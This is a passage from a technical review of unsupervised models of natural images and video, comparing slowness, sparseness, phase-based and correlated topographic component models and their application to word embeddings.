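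The receptive fields also differed in shape, with an average aspect ratio of 1.09 for the stable units, 1.73 for the sparse units and 1.02 for real cells. Both kinds of unit were more selective for orientation than real cells, with tuning widths of 38 and 37 degrees compared with 56.

The comparison was imperfect because the sparse units contained four filters and the stable ones two. But the researchers report similar deviations when they replaced the stability objective in their own model with measures of sparseness. They also calculated both objectives for pairs of Gabor filters with fixed orientation and frequency. Stability was highest when the phases differed by a quarter of a cycle and the receptive field was round, while sparseness peaked at other values.

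This favours stability as an explanation of complex cells, but the results of Lies and colleagues count against it. Real complex cells rarely have the many cycles that pure slowness predicts. In 130 recorded cells, only a few dimensions significantly affected a cell's response, whereas in simulated cells that Lies and colleagues optimised for slowness, an average of 80 out of 100 did. They infer that complex cells give up some invariance to remain selective.

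Körding and colleagues proposed an experiment that could distinguish between the objectives. If complex cells depend on stability, raising an animal under light that flashes at some rates should impair them without harming simple cells. They expected the critical rate to be around 10 flashes per second, based on the time scale of correlations in natural video.

Matteucci and Zoccolan (2020), in *Unsupervised experience with temporal continuity of the visual environment is causally involved*, tested the underlying idea by degrading the temporal continuity of what animals saw early in life. The animals had considerably fewer complex cells, and those cells functioned less well, but their simple cells developed normally. This is direct evidence that the order of visual experience matters for pooling, which experiments on computer models cannot provide.

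The finding fits a model that learns its layers separately. *Learning receptive field properties of complex cells in V1* first learns the simple cells from still photographs, then uses a two-minute video to learn which of them feed each complex cell. Still photographs with small random shifts produce similar complex cells, presumably because much of the change between video frames consists of small shifts.

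The bubbles model has fixed pools and uses temporal order to learn its filters, which correspond to simple cells. Matteucci and Zoccolan's experiment gives no sign that simple cells need temporal order to develop. This counts against the bubbles model as an account of development, though a statistical model can describe video well without describing how the cortex learns.

### Slowness and energy covariance

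Slow subspace analysis and the bubbles model both reward energies that persist over time. Slow subspace analysis does this by penalising changes in the pooled energy, and the bubbles model by making energies within a space-time pool jointly sparse. These criteria can rank the same filters very differently, as a simple example shows.

Suppose that an edge crosses a patch 12 pixels wide once every 100 frames, moving one pixel per frame. A wide pool covers the whole patch and is active for 12 frames. A narrow pool covers three pixels and is active for three. Both have the same constant energy for as long as the edge is inside them, and zero energy otherwise. Scale each pool so that its average energy is 1, as whitening would do. The results are:

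| Measure | Wide pool | Narrow pool |
|---|---|---|
| Share of frames with activity | 12% | 3% |
| Correlation of energies in successive frames | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Average squared change in energy | 1.4 | 22 |
| Covariance of energies in successive frames | 6.6 | 21 |
| Average square root of energy, averaged over five frames | 0.39 | 0.26 |

The wide pool changes more slowly, whether measured by the correlation or the average squared change. Lies and colleagues argue more generally that a stable response in a moving world requires a large receptive field, because a cell has to stop responding when something moves out of its receptive field.

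But the narrow pool has the higher covariance. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by a variance, and the narrow pool's energy has a much larger variance because its activity is concentrated in fewer frames. The same holds for a single component of unit variance:

cov(s(t)², s(t−τ)²) = ρ(τ) (kurt(s) + 2)

where ρ(τ) is the correlation between its energies at times t and t−τ. Of two components whose energies persist equally well, the sparser one has the larger energy covariance.

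Relatedly, Körding and colleagues described the objective in Hurri and Hyvärinen's single-filter experiment as biased towards filters that are both stable and sparse. The formula supports this description if g(s) = s², but the bias is less clear for log cosh, which Hurri and Hyvärinen used for their main result. Either way, finding localised filters with such an objective does not show that slowness alone would produce them.

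The last row of the table corresponds to the bubbles model, where G(b) = −√b. A pool scores better if the average square root of its energy is lower, so the narrow pool has the better score. It also does so if the pool covers only one frame, with 0.17 against 0.35. Pooling over five frames reduces the narrow pool's advantage but doesn't reverse it. In this example at least, the bubbles objective behaves like the mixtures of Lies and colleagues that still yield localised filters.

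The result from Lies and colleagues therefore refutes the claim that sparse and temporally stable subspaces coincide, at least for small patches and complete sets of filters. It does not refute the bubbles model, which they did not fit. That model assumes that energies are correlated over time and between components, which does not require the slowest filters to be the sparsest. The separation trials also remain valid, because they compared how accurately the objectives recovered known signals.

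The evidence from the maps becomes weaker because localised filters from the bubbles model look like those from topographic ICA, and sparseness can produce them without temporal information. One could find out what temporal pooling contributes to the filters by fitting the same model to the same patches in shuffled order, as Kayser and colleagues did for slow subspaces, and comparing both sets of filters on new video.

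## Phase and sign during a bubble

The bubbles objective contains only the squares of the components. Turning random frames of a video into negatives would therefore change the sign of every component in those frames without changing the objective. Ignoring the signs loses no information if, as assumed in the two-layer model, each component gets a new random sign at every time step. But when something moves steadily, the signs follow a pattern.

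### A grating that drifts past two filters

Suppose that a pattern of stripes, called a grating, drifts at constant speed past two filters. Both match its orientation and frequency, but their phases differ by a quarter of a cycle. Their outputs are

s₁(t) = A cos(ωt), s₂(t) = A sin(ωt)

where A depends on the contrast of the grating and ω is the angle by which its phase advances per frame. The summed energy, s₁² + s₂², equals A² in every frame. If A is 1, ω is 45° and the first frame falls at a phase of 22.5°, the outputs are:

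| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First filter | 0.92 | 0.38 | −0.38 | −0.92 | −0.92 | −0.38 | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| Second filter | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.38 | −0.38 | −0.92 | −0.92 | −0.38 |

The cycle repeats after the eighth frame. Over ten frames, the two filters produce 20 signs. For given magnitudes, the bubbles model assigns the same probability to all 2²⁰ (about a million) sign patterns. A steady drift at this speed can produce only 16 of them, eight in each direction.

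In the model, any steadiness in the summed energy is also due to chance. Even while the variance signal is constant, the sum of two squared Gaussian variables has a standard deviation as large as its mean.

Ordinary correlation may not reveal the order of the signs. For the drift above, the average of s₁(t) s₂(t−τ) is −(A²/2) sin ωτ. A drift in the opposite direction gives the negative of this, so the two cancel if both directions are equally common. Each filter's own autocovariance is (A²/2) cos ωτ, which averages to zero across bursts if their phase steps are spread evenly around the circle. Such a video would have no linear correlation over time, but two successive frames would still be enough to predict the rest of a burst, because they show how far the phase moves per frame. Removing linear correlations over time, as Hurri and Hyvärinen did before fitting their filters, would therefore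 leave this order intact.

### Separate amplitudes and phases

Cadieu and Olshausen, in *Learning Transformational Invariants from Natural Movies*, start from the same observation as the bubbles model, that a component is roughly a smooth envelope multiplied by a quickly changing variable. But they model the second factor too. Their basis vectors come in pairs, Aᵢ and Bᵢ, and each pair has an amplitude aᵢ(t) and a phase θᵢ(t):

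I(x, y, t) = Σᵢ aᵢ(t) [cos θᵢ(t) Aᵢ(x, y) + sin θᵢ(t) Bᵢ(x, y)] + noise.

For the drifting grating, one pair is enough. Its amplitude stays constant and its phase advances by ω per frame.

The first layer of the model minimises the squared reconstruction error plus two penalties on the amplitudes,

λ Σ aᵢ(t) + Σ (aᵢ(t) − aᵢ(t−1))²

where both sums run over all pairs and frames. The first penalty makes the amplitudes sparse and the second makes them slow. Neither restricts the phases. A second layer then describes how the phases change:

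θᵢ(t) − θᵢ(t−1) = Σₖ Dᵢₖ wₖ(t) + noise.

Each wₖ(t) is a hidden variable, usually near zero, that turns one pattern of phase shifts on or off. The weights Dᵢₖ define the pattern. A given movement across the stripes advances the phase of a pair with a 4-pixel period four times as far as that of a pair with a 16-pixel period, so in the pattern for that movement, the weight must be four times as large for the 4-pixel pair. The model leaves out the phase of any pair with zero amplitude because that phase is undefined.

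Cadieu and Olshausen fitted 400 pairs and 100 shift patterns to patches of 20 × 20 pixels from nature films. The members of each pair became localised, oriented filters roughly a quarter of a cycle apart. The researchers then applied single shift patterns to still patches. Some patterns moved the whole patch, others moved only part of it, and a few stretched or warped it. A pattern produced similar movement whatever the orientation or frequency of the structure in the patch. The researchers could not interpret every pattern, and they suspected some came from movements too fast for the frame rate. For example, a phase step of 200° forwards is the same as one of 160° backwards.

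The phases in real video are less regular than in the grating example. Olshausen, Cadieu and Warland, in *Learning real and complex overcomplete representations from the statistics of natural images*, encoded a sequence of 96 frames with the same kind of first layer. The amplitudes persisted, while the two signed coefficients of a pair rose and fell from frame to frame. Motion appeared as a straight ramp in phase while the amplitude was large. In a second example, of 50 frames, the phases could be rather erratic with the first layer alone but became much more regular once the second layer influenced them. Some of that regularity arises because the model favors phase shifts that fit its patterns, so the smoother curves are weaker evidence about the video than the ramps.

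The phases of different pairs also depend on each other, even in still images. *Modeling Image Structure with Factorized Phase-Coupled Boltzmann Machines* (2010) describes a model that learns pairs of this kind from photographs and then adds hidden units for the sums and differences of their phases. Chuang and Olshausen adapted a 2012 version of the amplitude-and-phase model in *A model of V1 complex cells based on factorizing amplitude and phase* (2025). They object that the standard model of complex cells discards phase, and represent local deformations of an image as coordinated phase shifts. They propose using both amplitude and phase to model the next visual area, V2.

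### Presence and appearance

Berkes, Turner and Sahani (2009), in *A Structured Model of Video Reproduces Primary Visual Cortical Organisation*, separate a feature's presence from its appearance instead. Feature i has a variable cᵢ(t), which is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent, and several appearance variables gᵢⱼ(t), each with its own basis vector Aᵢⱼ:

x(t) = Σᵢ cᵢ(t) Σⱼ gᵢⱼ(t) Aᵢⱼ + noise.

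The probability that a feature is present depends on whether it was present in the previous frame. Each appearance variable follows

gᵢⱼ(t) = ρᵢⱼ gᵢⱼ(t−1) + noise

where the noise is Gaussian and keeps the variance at 1. In the terms of the bubbles model, cᵢ is a variance signal with only two values, shared by a whole group of components. If every ρ were zero, the appearance variables would be the white noise z of the bubbles model. With ρ close to 1, a component tends to keep its sign from one frame to the next.

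The data came from a camera on the head of a cat exploring a new environment. Berkes and colleagues reduced patches of 400 pixels to 81 dimensions and began with 30 features of six basis vectors each. Their fitting method drives unnecessary basis vectors to zero, so the data determine the size of each group, whereas in the bubbles model the modeller has to choose it. The method kept 96 basis vectors, and most features had between two and four. The basis vectors within a feature had similar positions, orientations and frequencies but different phases. Other researchers had found the same pattern in pairs of simple cells recorded with a single electrode in cat visual cortex.

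Berkes and colleagues also tested the fitted model with a drifting grating. The inferred probability that the matching feature was present rose quickly to almost 1 and stayed there, while the feature's appearance variables oscillated with the grating's phase. Physiologists measure this kind of oscillation by dividing its size by the average response, and call a cell simple if the ratio exceeds 1. The ratio was at most 0.28 for the presence variables and at least 1.45 for the appearance variables.

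The model can follow a drift in this way but can't predict its direction, because each appearance variable depends only on its own past. The two filters in the grating example satisfy

s₁(t) = cos ω s₁(t−1) − sin ω s₂(t−1)

s₂(t) = sin ω s₁(t−1) + cos ω s₂(t−1)

so each output also depends on the other's past. Berkes and colleagues suggest adding such cross terms to represent direction. Fixed cross terms would help only for features that usually drift one way, however, since the opposite drift reverses the signs of both terms and the best fixed weights for an even mixture are zero. The variables wₖ(t) in Cadieu and Olshausen's model avoid this difficulty because they can change from frame to frame.

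### Movement from one component to another

A model can also represent movement without phase variables, through changes in which components are active. *The Sparse Manifold Transform* (Chen, Paiton and Olshausen, 2018) starts with a sparse code that has many more basis vectors than the patch has pixels. Most of the basis vectors are Gabor-like, with a position, an orientation and a size. If one arranges them by these properties, the active coefficients tend to form the clusters that Hyvärinen called bubbles. Chen and colleagues interpret each cluster as an approximation to a single feature that lies between the available basis vectors. As the feature moves, activity shifts from some coefficients to others.

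To describe this movement, they multiply the list of coefficients α(t) by a matrix P, which gives a shorter list β(t) = P α(t). They choose P to minimise the sum over time of

‖β(t) − ½β(t−1) − ½β(t+1)‖²

while keeping the entries of β uncorrelated and at unit variance. The expression is zero if β moves in a straight line at constant speed. Slow feature analysis would instead minimise the movement itself.

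Chen and colleagues applied this to patches of 20 × 20 pixels from natural video, with 4,000 basis vectors and 200 entries in β. The sparse coefficients varied a lot from frame to frame, while β changed smoothly. Chen and colleagues could still reconstruct a good approximation of the frames from β. Pooled magnitudes alone can't determine which side of an edge is light, so this reconstruction shows that the smoothness did not come from discarding phase.

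Random signs are a better approximation for widely spaced frames than for closely spaced ones. If the phase of a pattern advances by 90° in 40 milliseconds, the lag that Hurri and Hyvärinen used, a matching filter's outputs have a correlation of zero at that lag. At the example sequence's 90 frames per second, the phase advances by only 25° per frame, and the correlation between successive outputs is about 0.91.

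The matrix P can also be used to group basis vectors. Each basis vector corresponds to one column of P, and Chen and colleagues treat two as related if their columns point in similar directions. For each of the 500 basis vectors that were easiest to describe, they found the nine nearest neighbours by this measure and the nine nearest by pixel similarity. The neighbours found using P were more alike in length and orientation. However, pixel similarity is a weak baseline. Two filters a quarter of a cycle apart in phase have almost no pixel similarity, even at the same place and orientation, but energy correlation would link them.

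*Topographic VAEs learn Equivariant Capsules* adapts the bubbles model itself so that activity can move within a group. Keller and Welling arrange the components of each group, which they call a capsule, in a ring. In a bubble, the energy of component i correlates with its own energy in the previous frame. They shift this relationship by one position:

cov(sᵢ(t)², sᵢ₋₁(t−1)²) > 0.

The pool of hidden variables moves one step around the ring each frame, so an active component makes activity in the next component more likely one frame later.

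They compared shifted pools with fixed ones and with an ordinary variational autoencoder, a neural network of the same general kind but without pools. The training sequences showed simple shapes whose horizontal position, vertical position, orientation or scale changed step by step. There were 15 capsules with 15 components each. For each property, the researchers measured the correlation between the change in the property and the distance that activity had moved around the ring:

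| Model | Horizontal | Vertical | Orientation | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted pools, two thirds of the sequence | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Shifted pools, one third of the sequence | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Fixed pools, as in the bubbles model | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| No pools | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.52 |

Fixed pools did no better than no pools on this measure. They did reduce another error, which compares a later activation with a shifted copy of an earlier one, from 6,934 to 1,951, and the longer shifted pools reduced it to 1,034. Keller and Welling warn that this error can be misleadingly low if the activity in a capsule hardly changes, which fixed pools encourage.

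The artificial sequences suited the shifted pools unusually well because each one was cyclic, moved one step per frame and had as many steps as the ring had positions. Objects in natural video change speed and direction, but a fixed shift of one position per frame does not allow for this.

Even so, the result shows that energies can carry the order of a transformation if a group has enough members. In the grating example, two energies are not enough. Reversing the drift changes only the sign of s₂, so both energies stay the same. But a third filter halfway between them in phase has the output s₃ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and the energy

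s₃² = ½(s₁² + s₂²) + s₁s₂.

The three energies therefore determine whether s₁ and s₂ have the same sign. When the grating drifts slowly in one direction, the energies peak in the order s₁, s₃, s₂, and when it drifts in the opposite direction, they peak in the order s₁, s₂, s₃. Only the overall sign of the outputs remains unknown, because replacing the grating with its negative leaves all three energies unchanged. An overcomplete code can include the third filter in the same plane, but a complete, orthogonal set of filters cannot.

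### Finding groups and describing their activity

In these models, magnitudes help to find which components belong together and then describe each group's activity. The drifting grating is a serious objection to the second use, because the energies of a pair don't reveal the direction of drift.

For the first use, the order of the phases matters much less. Suppose that a pair's amplitude a is independent of its phase, and that all phases are equally common. The energy covariance at a single moment is then

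cov(s₁², s₂²) = E{a⁴}/8 − (E{a²})²/4.

The covariance of the components' energies is the same whether the phase advances steadily or jumps at random. If the grating is present for a fraction p of the time, always at the same contrast, and each component has unit variance, the covariance is 1/(2p) − 1. For a grating present 10 per cent of the time, this is 4, compared with 9 for Gaussian z's and a variance signal active equally often.

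The covariance is smaller here because one filter's response is near zero when the other's is at its peak. It is zero if the grating is present half the time and −0.5 if the grating is always present. Energy correlation can therefore miss a pair of components that clearly belong together if their shared feature is rarely absent and varies little in strength.

Pooling over time partly makes up for the alternation. Suppose p is again 0.1 and the grating is either present in both frames or absent from both. The energy covariance at a lag of τ is then 9 + 5 cos 2ωτ between a component and its own past, and 9 − 5 cos 2ωτ between a component and the other component's past. Which is larger depends on the lag, but their average is 9 at every lag, the same value as for random signs.

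The experiments give this limited support. Cadieu and Olshausen trained the first layer of their model before adding the second, so their filters formed pairs without any assumption about how phases move. The filters then changed little when they added the second layer. But they had fixed the group size at two in advance, and training that starts from a good solution may stay near it.

Berkes and colleagues let the group sizes vary and repeated their experiment with the frames shuffled. The features still combined filters with similar orientations and unrelated phases, but their frequencies no longer matched well. Most of the surviving features kept all six basis vectors, and the total rose from 96 to 122. The order of the frames therefore helped to determine the boundaries between groups. Shuffling does not show whether magnitudes or signs were responsible, since it destroys the persistence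 of both presence and appearance.

Reversing the contrast of randomly chosen frames would be a more selective control, because it would remove the linear correlations over time but leave the order of the frames and every energy unchanged. If the model of Berkes and colleagues found the same groups in such a video, the tendency of features to stay present from frame to frame would be enough to explain them.

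Experiments on cats raised under flashing light offer a rough biological parallel. According to Berkes and colleagues, when the light flashed eight times a second, the cats' simple cells kept their spatial structure, apart from an increase in width, but mostly lost their preference for a direction of movement. Slower flashes had further effects, including more cells without a preferred orientation.

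The choice of magnitude statistic can change the groups as well, as the slow and sparse subspaces of Lies and colleagues showed.

The order of the phases should improve the grouping itself in one situation. Suppose two gratings always appear and disappear together but drift at different speeds, and two filters respond to each. All four filters share a variance signal, so a model that pools energies would put them in one group of four. But the phases advance at a different rate in each pair, which separates the group into two planes. A model needs the signs to detect that the gratings move independently, because the magnitudes alone show only that they occur together.

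## Models that use correlated signs as well

The signs of components can also be related at a single moment. If two filters with the same light and dark sides lie end to end along a long edge, the edge gives both outputs the same sign, so they have sign correlation as well as energy correlation. Sasaki, Gutmann and colleagues (2013) use this example, among others, in *Correlated topographic analysis* to argue that models of grouped components should allow both. A plot of two components with only energy correlation looks like a bow tie, and sign correlation tilts it.

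### Why ICA and its topographic variants miss sign correlation

After whitening, the covariance between two outputs is wᵢᵀwⱼ, the inner product of their filters. ICA and topographic ICA normally keep the filters orthogonal, so this covariance is zero for any data. Measuring the linear correlations of the fitted components therefore cannot show whether the true components are correlated.

The constraint also distorts the estimated components. If two true components have unit variance and a correlation of 0.5, the filters that recover them are 60° apart in the whitened space, whereas orthogonal filters are 90° apart. If the 30° error is split equally between the two filters, each is off by 15°, and the first output is proportional to s₁ − 0.27s₂ instead of s₁.

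Removing the constraint that outputs be uncorrelated doesn't let ICA recover the correlation between sources. In *Simultaneous Estimation of Non-Gaussian Components and their Correlation Structure*, Sasaki, Gutmann and colleagues (2015) fitted ICA by maximum likelihood without this constraint. Two sources with a correlation of 0.499 produced estimates with a correlation of 0.01. The likelihood still assumes independent sources, and its term log |det W| is largest, for filters of unit length, when the filters are orthogonal.

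The objective of topographic ICA also ignores signs because, like that of the bubbles model, it contains only squared outputs.

### One model for both kinds of correlation

In *Learning Topographic Representations for Linearly Correlated Components* (2011), Sasaki, Gutmann and colleagues first arranged components by sign correlation alone. In *Topographic Analysis of Correlated Components* (2012), they added energy correlation and wrote that the usual assumption of uncorrelated components may be "rather strict". The 2013 paper gives the fullest account of the resulting method, correlated topographic analysis.

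The model again multiplies a variance signal by a Gaussian variable:

sᵢ = σᵢ zᵢ.

Here σᵢ is the variance signal, previously written vᵢ. The σ's are positive and independent of the z's, which have mean zero. But neighbouring z's may now be correlated with each other, as may neighbouring σ's. This gives four possibilities:

| Neighbouring σ² | Neighbouring z | Neighbouring components | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
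| Uncorrelated | Uncorrelated | Independent | ICA |
| Correlated | Uncorrelated | Energy correlation only | Topographic ICA |
| Uncorrelated | Correlated | Sign correlation, very weak energy correlation | No separate model |
| Correlated | Correlated | Both | Correlated topographic analysis |

(In the rows where the σ² are uncorrelated, the model makes the σ's fully independent.) The linear covariance of two components is

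cov(sᵢ, sⱼ) = E{σᵢσⱼ} cov(zᵢ, zⱼ).

Since the σ's are positive, two components have sign correlation exactly when their z's do. For the energies, one needs the average of zᵢ²zⱼ². For Gaussian variables with mean zero, this equals E{zᵢ²}E{zⱼ²} + 2 cov(zᵢ, zⱼ)², which leads to

cov(sᵢ², sⱼ²) = E{zᵢ²} E{zⱼ²} cov(σᵢ², σⱼ²) + 2E{σᵢ²σⱼ²} cov(zᵢ, zⱼ)².

The first term is the energy covariance of topographic ICA. The second comes from sign correlation and is never negative, because it contains the square of the covariance. Correlated signs therefore add to energy correlation whether the two components tend to have the same sign or opposite signs. If the σ's are constant and the z's have unit variance and a correlation of r, only the second term remains and equals 2r², as it does for a Gaussian signal and its own past.

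Energy correlation can exist without sign correlation, because the first term can be positive when the second is zero. In this model, sign correlation also implies energy correlation unless the σ² are negatively correlated. A method that measures only energies could in principle detect both kinds of dependence, but the effect of sign correlation on the energies can be very small.

The earlier variance signal has σ² equal to 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. If two components share this signal and their z's have a correlation of 0.4, their energy covariance is 9 + 2 × 10 × 0.16 = 12.2, compared with 9 for uncorrelated z's, and their energy correlation rises from 0.31 to 0.42. If their variance signals are independent, the energy covariance is only 0.32 and the energy correlation is about 0.01. The linear correlation also falls from 0.4 to 0.04, because the two components are rarely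 active together.

When two components share their whole variance signal, sign correlation does not help to find the group. Any invertible mixture of the two is again the same σ multiplied by a pair of Gaussian variables. There are therefore always axes in their plane along which the components are uncorrelated, and the correlated and uncorrelated descriptions fit the data equally well. After whitening, the energy covariance in the example returns to 9. Sign correlation adds information only if the variance signals differ at least partly or the z's are not Gaussian.

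### An objective that depends on signs

As with the bubbles model, the exact likelihood contains an integral over hidden variables that is intractable. Sasaki and colleagues set σᵢ = (uᵢ₋₁ + uᵢ + vᵢ)^(−1/2), where the positive variable uᵢ affects components i and i + 1, and vᵢ affects only component i. (This vᵢ is not a variance signal.) With two approximations similar to the one in topographic ICA, they obtained

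p(s) ∝ Πᵢ exp(−√aᵢ |sᵢ| − √bᵢ √(sᵢ² + sᵢ₊₁² + 2ρᵢsᵢsᵢ₊₁)).

The scales aᵢ and bᵢ determine the weight of the separate and shared terms, and ρᵢ determines the role of the signs. If every b goes to zero, this becomes the Laplacian density of ICA. If every a goes to zero and every ρ is zero, it becomes a topographic ICA model with two components per pool. Correlated topographic analysis sets a and b to 1 and ρ to −1, so that

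log p(s) = −Σᵢ |sᵢ| − Σᵢ |sᵢ − sᵢ₊₁| + constant.

For a single pair of neighbours, the outputs (2, 2) and (2, 0) each contribute −4 to the log density, and (2, −2) contributes −8. When the first component is active, a second one with the same sign and size therefore adds no penalty, while one of the same size with the opposite sign doubles it. Topographic ICA assigns (2, 2) and (2, −2) the same probability.

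Fixing ρ at −1 is a strong assumption, since it makes every pair of neighbours positively correlated. Sasaki and colleagues would have preferred to estimate a, b and ρ from the data, but they had no formula for the constant that makes the density integrate to 1. They compared the approximation with the original model by drawing a million two-component samples from each. The two models had similar linear and energy correlations when the z's were strongly correlated. However, the approximation had stronger energy correlations and a kurtosis of about 2.1 instead of 3.4.

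The objective is also harder to maximise. Gradient ascent from random filters often stops at a local maximum where the components are in nearly random order. In one of the 2011 experiments, Sasaki and colleagues put the components in the correct order by hand, but this slightly lowered the part of the objective that depends on order. That part rose above its original value only when they also corrected the signs.

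The 2013 method first runs ICA, then searches for the order and signs that give neighbouring components the smallest differences, and finally uses the result as the starting point for maximising the full objective. The search uses dynamic programming, which builds a long ordering from the best solutions to shorter ones. The computation required grows with the cube of the number of components. The method determines all the signs relative to one another, so only a reversal of all the signs together remains undetermined, whereas ICA leaves the sign of each component undetermined.

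### Simulations with known sources

Sasaki and colleagues tested the three methods on 20 sources arranged in a ring, with 30,000 observations and 100 trials for each row of the table above. Where the z's were correlated, neighbours had a correlation of 0.4. Where the σ's were correlated, each was the sum of three independent exponential variables, some of which it shared with its neighbours. Otherwise, each σ was a single exponential variable. They also added an ordering step to the original topographic ICA algorithm.

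With correlated z's and independent σ's, the energy correlation between two neighbours averaged 0.019, which matches the formula's value of 1.28/68. The linear correlation is 0.2. Topographic ICA could not recover the order of these sources, but correlated topographic analysis could. With correlated σ's, the formula gives an energy correlation of about 0.15 without sign correlation and 0.25 with it. Correlated topographic analysis was the only method that recovered the order in all three arrangements with dependent neighbours.

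The model separated the sources themselves less well than ICA and topographic ICA did when the sources had no sign correlation, presumably because fixing ρ imposed correlations that didn't exist. It did about as well as the other methods or better when the sources did have sign correlation.

### Edges that continue one another

For natural images, the researchers used 100,000 patches of 20 × 20 pixels, kept 252 principal components and arranged the filters on a grid where each had eight neighbours. As in topographic ICA, the basis vectors were localised and oriented, and neighbours had similar positions and orientations, but here the phases of neighbours were also related. The phases formed four clusters, and most basis vectors had a phase near +90° or −90°, which makes them edges instead of bars.

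The 2011 study found the same clusters and also measured the relative positions of neighbours. Their variance along the preferred orientation was 0.113, compared with 0.059 for topographic ICA. The variance across it was nearly the same for the two methods, at 0.066 and 0.067. Neighbours therefore tended to lie end to end, like pieces of one long contour.

Energy correlation can link an edge filter and a bar filter at the same spot, as in the energy model of complex cells, whereas sign correlation links filters of matching polarity along a contour. Pooling the energies of these polarity-matched filters would probably preserve more of the preference for phase.

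The next experiment used the responses of 144 simulated complex cells, at 36 positions and four orientations, to 100,000 natural image patches. The cells followed the energy model, with a logarithm applied to their outputs. The components were mainly long contours, star-like patterns and "end-stopping" features, which respond to a line that ends at a particular place. The three kinds occupied separate regions of the map. When the researchers replaced the photographs with Gaussian noise that had the same covariances, the contours and end-stopping features disappeared but the stars remained. The stars therefore came mostly from the simulated cells rather than the structure of photographs.

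Topographic ICA gave shorter contours and a less orderly map, but the comparison is uneven because the researchers optimised the initial order only for their own method in this experiment.

### Words in place of images

The text experiment started with the 200,000 most frequent words in 51,126 English Wikipedia articles. For each word, Sasaki and colleagues counted how often each of 1,000 common context words occurred within two positions of it. They added 1 to each count, took the logarithm, standardised each context word's values and reduced the 1,000 dimensions to 60. They estimated 60 components, which they called categories, and arranged them in a ring.

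These data have no time order, because each observation is a dictionary entry that summarises a word's use across all the articles. Shuffling the observations would therefore change nothing. Two categories have correlated energies if the same words tend to have large values on both, so the experiment tests grouping by meaning but not temporal coherence.

Words with similar meanings had similar profiles. The names of four languages all peaked at the same category, as did several colours. Years in the late 1800s and late 1900s both had a large positive value on one category, but only those in the late 1900s also had a large negative value on another, so the signed values distinguish the two sets directly.

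Neighbouring categories were often related. A category of time units such as "week" and "month" was followed by one with "few" and "several", then by one of numerals. Another sequence ran from "published" and "newspaper" through "marvel" and "comics" to "albums" and "songs". A third went from "singer" and "actor" to personal names, then to "minister" and "deputy", and a fourth from politicians to constitutional law, then to university education. Sasaki and colleagues selected these sequences, so the examples don't show how consistent the ordering was.

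For a broader test, they used WordNet, a database that links words by meaning. They took the 40 words with the largest absolute values in each category and measured the similarity of two words by the shortest path between them in the database. They averaged the 30 highest similarities within each category and between each pair of neighbouring categories, leaving out words that WordNet did not contain. Some categories, such as those made up of numbers, were excluded entirely.

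Within categories, similarity was always higher than for random words, and the new method scored almost the same as topographic ICA. Between neighbouring categories, the new method typically scored higher. The researchers ran the new method nine times from different starting points. Comparing its highest-objective run with the best topographic ICA run gave a p-value of 0.045, and comparing its lowest-objective run with the same ICA run gave 0.162.

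This is weak evidence that signs improve the grouping. The better p-value is barely below the usual 0.05 threshold, and a t-test treats the measurements as independent, although each category belongs to two neighbouring pairs. The test supports the claim that both methods find meaningful categories much more clearly than the claim that one method is better.

Later work on text shows how much the correlation of energies can reveal without using signs. Oyama, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings*, applied ICA to word embeddings, which are vectors that a small neural network learns from the contexts of words. The 300 components had zero linear correlation by construction, but many pairs had correlated energies. The average product of two energies, which is 1 for independent components, was 1.93 for a component about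 cooked dishes and one about beer. It was 0.99 for the dishes component and one with words such as "astronomer" and "philosopher".

For each of 100 components, they then asked the language model GPT-4o mini which of two others had more closely related top words. One was the component with the most strongly correlated energy, and the other was drawn at random from the 30 per cent with the weakest correlations. The model chose the strongly correlated component in 69 per cent of comparisons and the random one in 27 per cent. With the fifth most strongly correlated component instead of the first, the figures were 56.5 and 40.5 per cent. Energy correlation therefore reflects similarity in meaning to some extent in these embeddings. Since ICA had already removed all linear correlation, the result doesn't show whether signs would have worked better.

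The words that contribute most to a high energy correlation often combine the meanings of both components. For one component about DNA and another about acids, these words were "ribose" and "deoxyribose". One can therefore see which words activate both components by directly inspecting the products of the two energies that are averaged.

Fitting the grouping together with the components was less successful for embeddings. *Axis Tour* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2024) compared topographic ICA with a simpler procedure that runs ordinary ICA and then orders the components so that the top words of neighbours have similar embeddings. Within stretches of ten components, the average similarity of neighbours was 0.23 for topographic ICA with narrow neighbourhoods and 0.24 for the simpler procedure. But with topographic ICA, the similarity varied about twice as much from one pair of neighbours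 to the next. Its related components formed local clusters, such as one of countries, with abrupt changes elsewhere. With much wider neighbourhoods, its average fell to 0.13. The comparison favours the simpler procedure because that procedure directly maximises this kind of similarity.

### Learning the dependencies from the data

Correlated topographic analysis still prescribes which components depend on each other, since every component must resemble its neighbours. The 2015 model removes this restriction. Given its hidden variables, the components follow a Gaussian distribution with a random precision matrix, which is the inverse of the covariance matrix. A zero in this matrix means that two components are independent once all the others are known. The model builds the matrix from independent non-negative variables uᵢⱼ, so that the exponent of the density becomes

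−½ [Σᵢ uᵢᵢ sᵢ² + Σᵢ<ⱼ uᵢⱼ (sᵢ − sⱼ)²].

A large uᵢⱼ pulls two components towards the same value, and a large uᵢᵢ pulls one towards zero. The determinant of the precision matrix links all the u's, which makes the integral over them intractable. Sasaki and colleagues replaced it with the product of the uᵢᵢ, which is never larger than the determinant. For a suitable distribution of the u's, the result is

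log p(s) = −Σᵢ mᵢᵢ |sᵢ| − Σᵢ<ⱼ mᵢⱼ |sᵢ − sⱼ| − log Z.

The weights mᵢⱼ in the dependency matrix M are never negative. If every weight off the diagonal is zero, the model is ICA with Laplacian components. If the weights are 1 on the diagonal and between neighbours, and zero elsewhere, it is correlated topographic analysis.

To avoid computing the constant Z, Sasaki and colleagues used score matching, as Köster and Hyvärinen had done for pooling weights. For a density p(x) of the whitened data, score matching minimises

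J = E{Σₖ [½ψₖ² + ∂ψₖ/∂xₖ]}, with ψₖ = ∂ log p/∂xₖ.

A single component shows why this is convenient. If log p(s) = −mG(s) − log Z, then ψ = −mG′(s), and

J = ½m² E{G′(s)²} − m E{G″(s)}.

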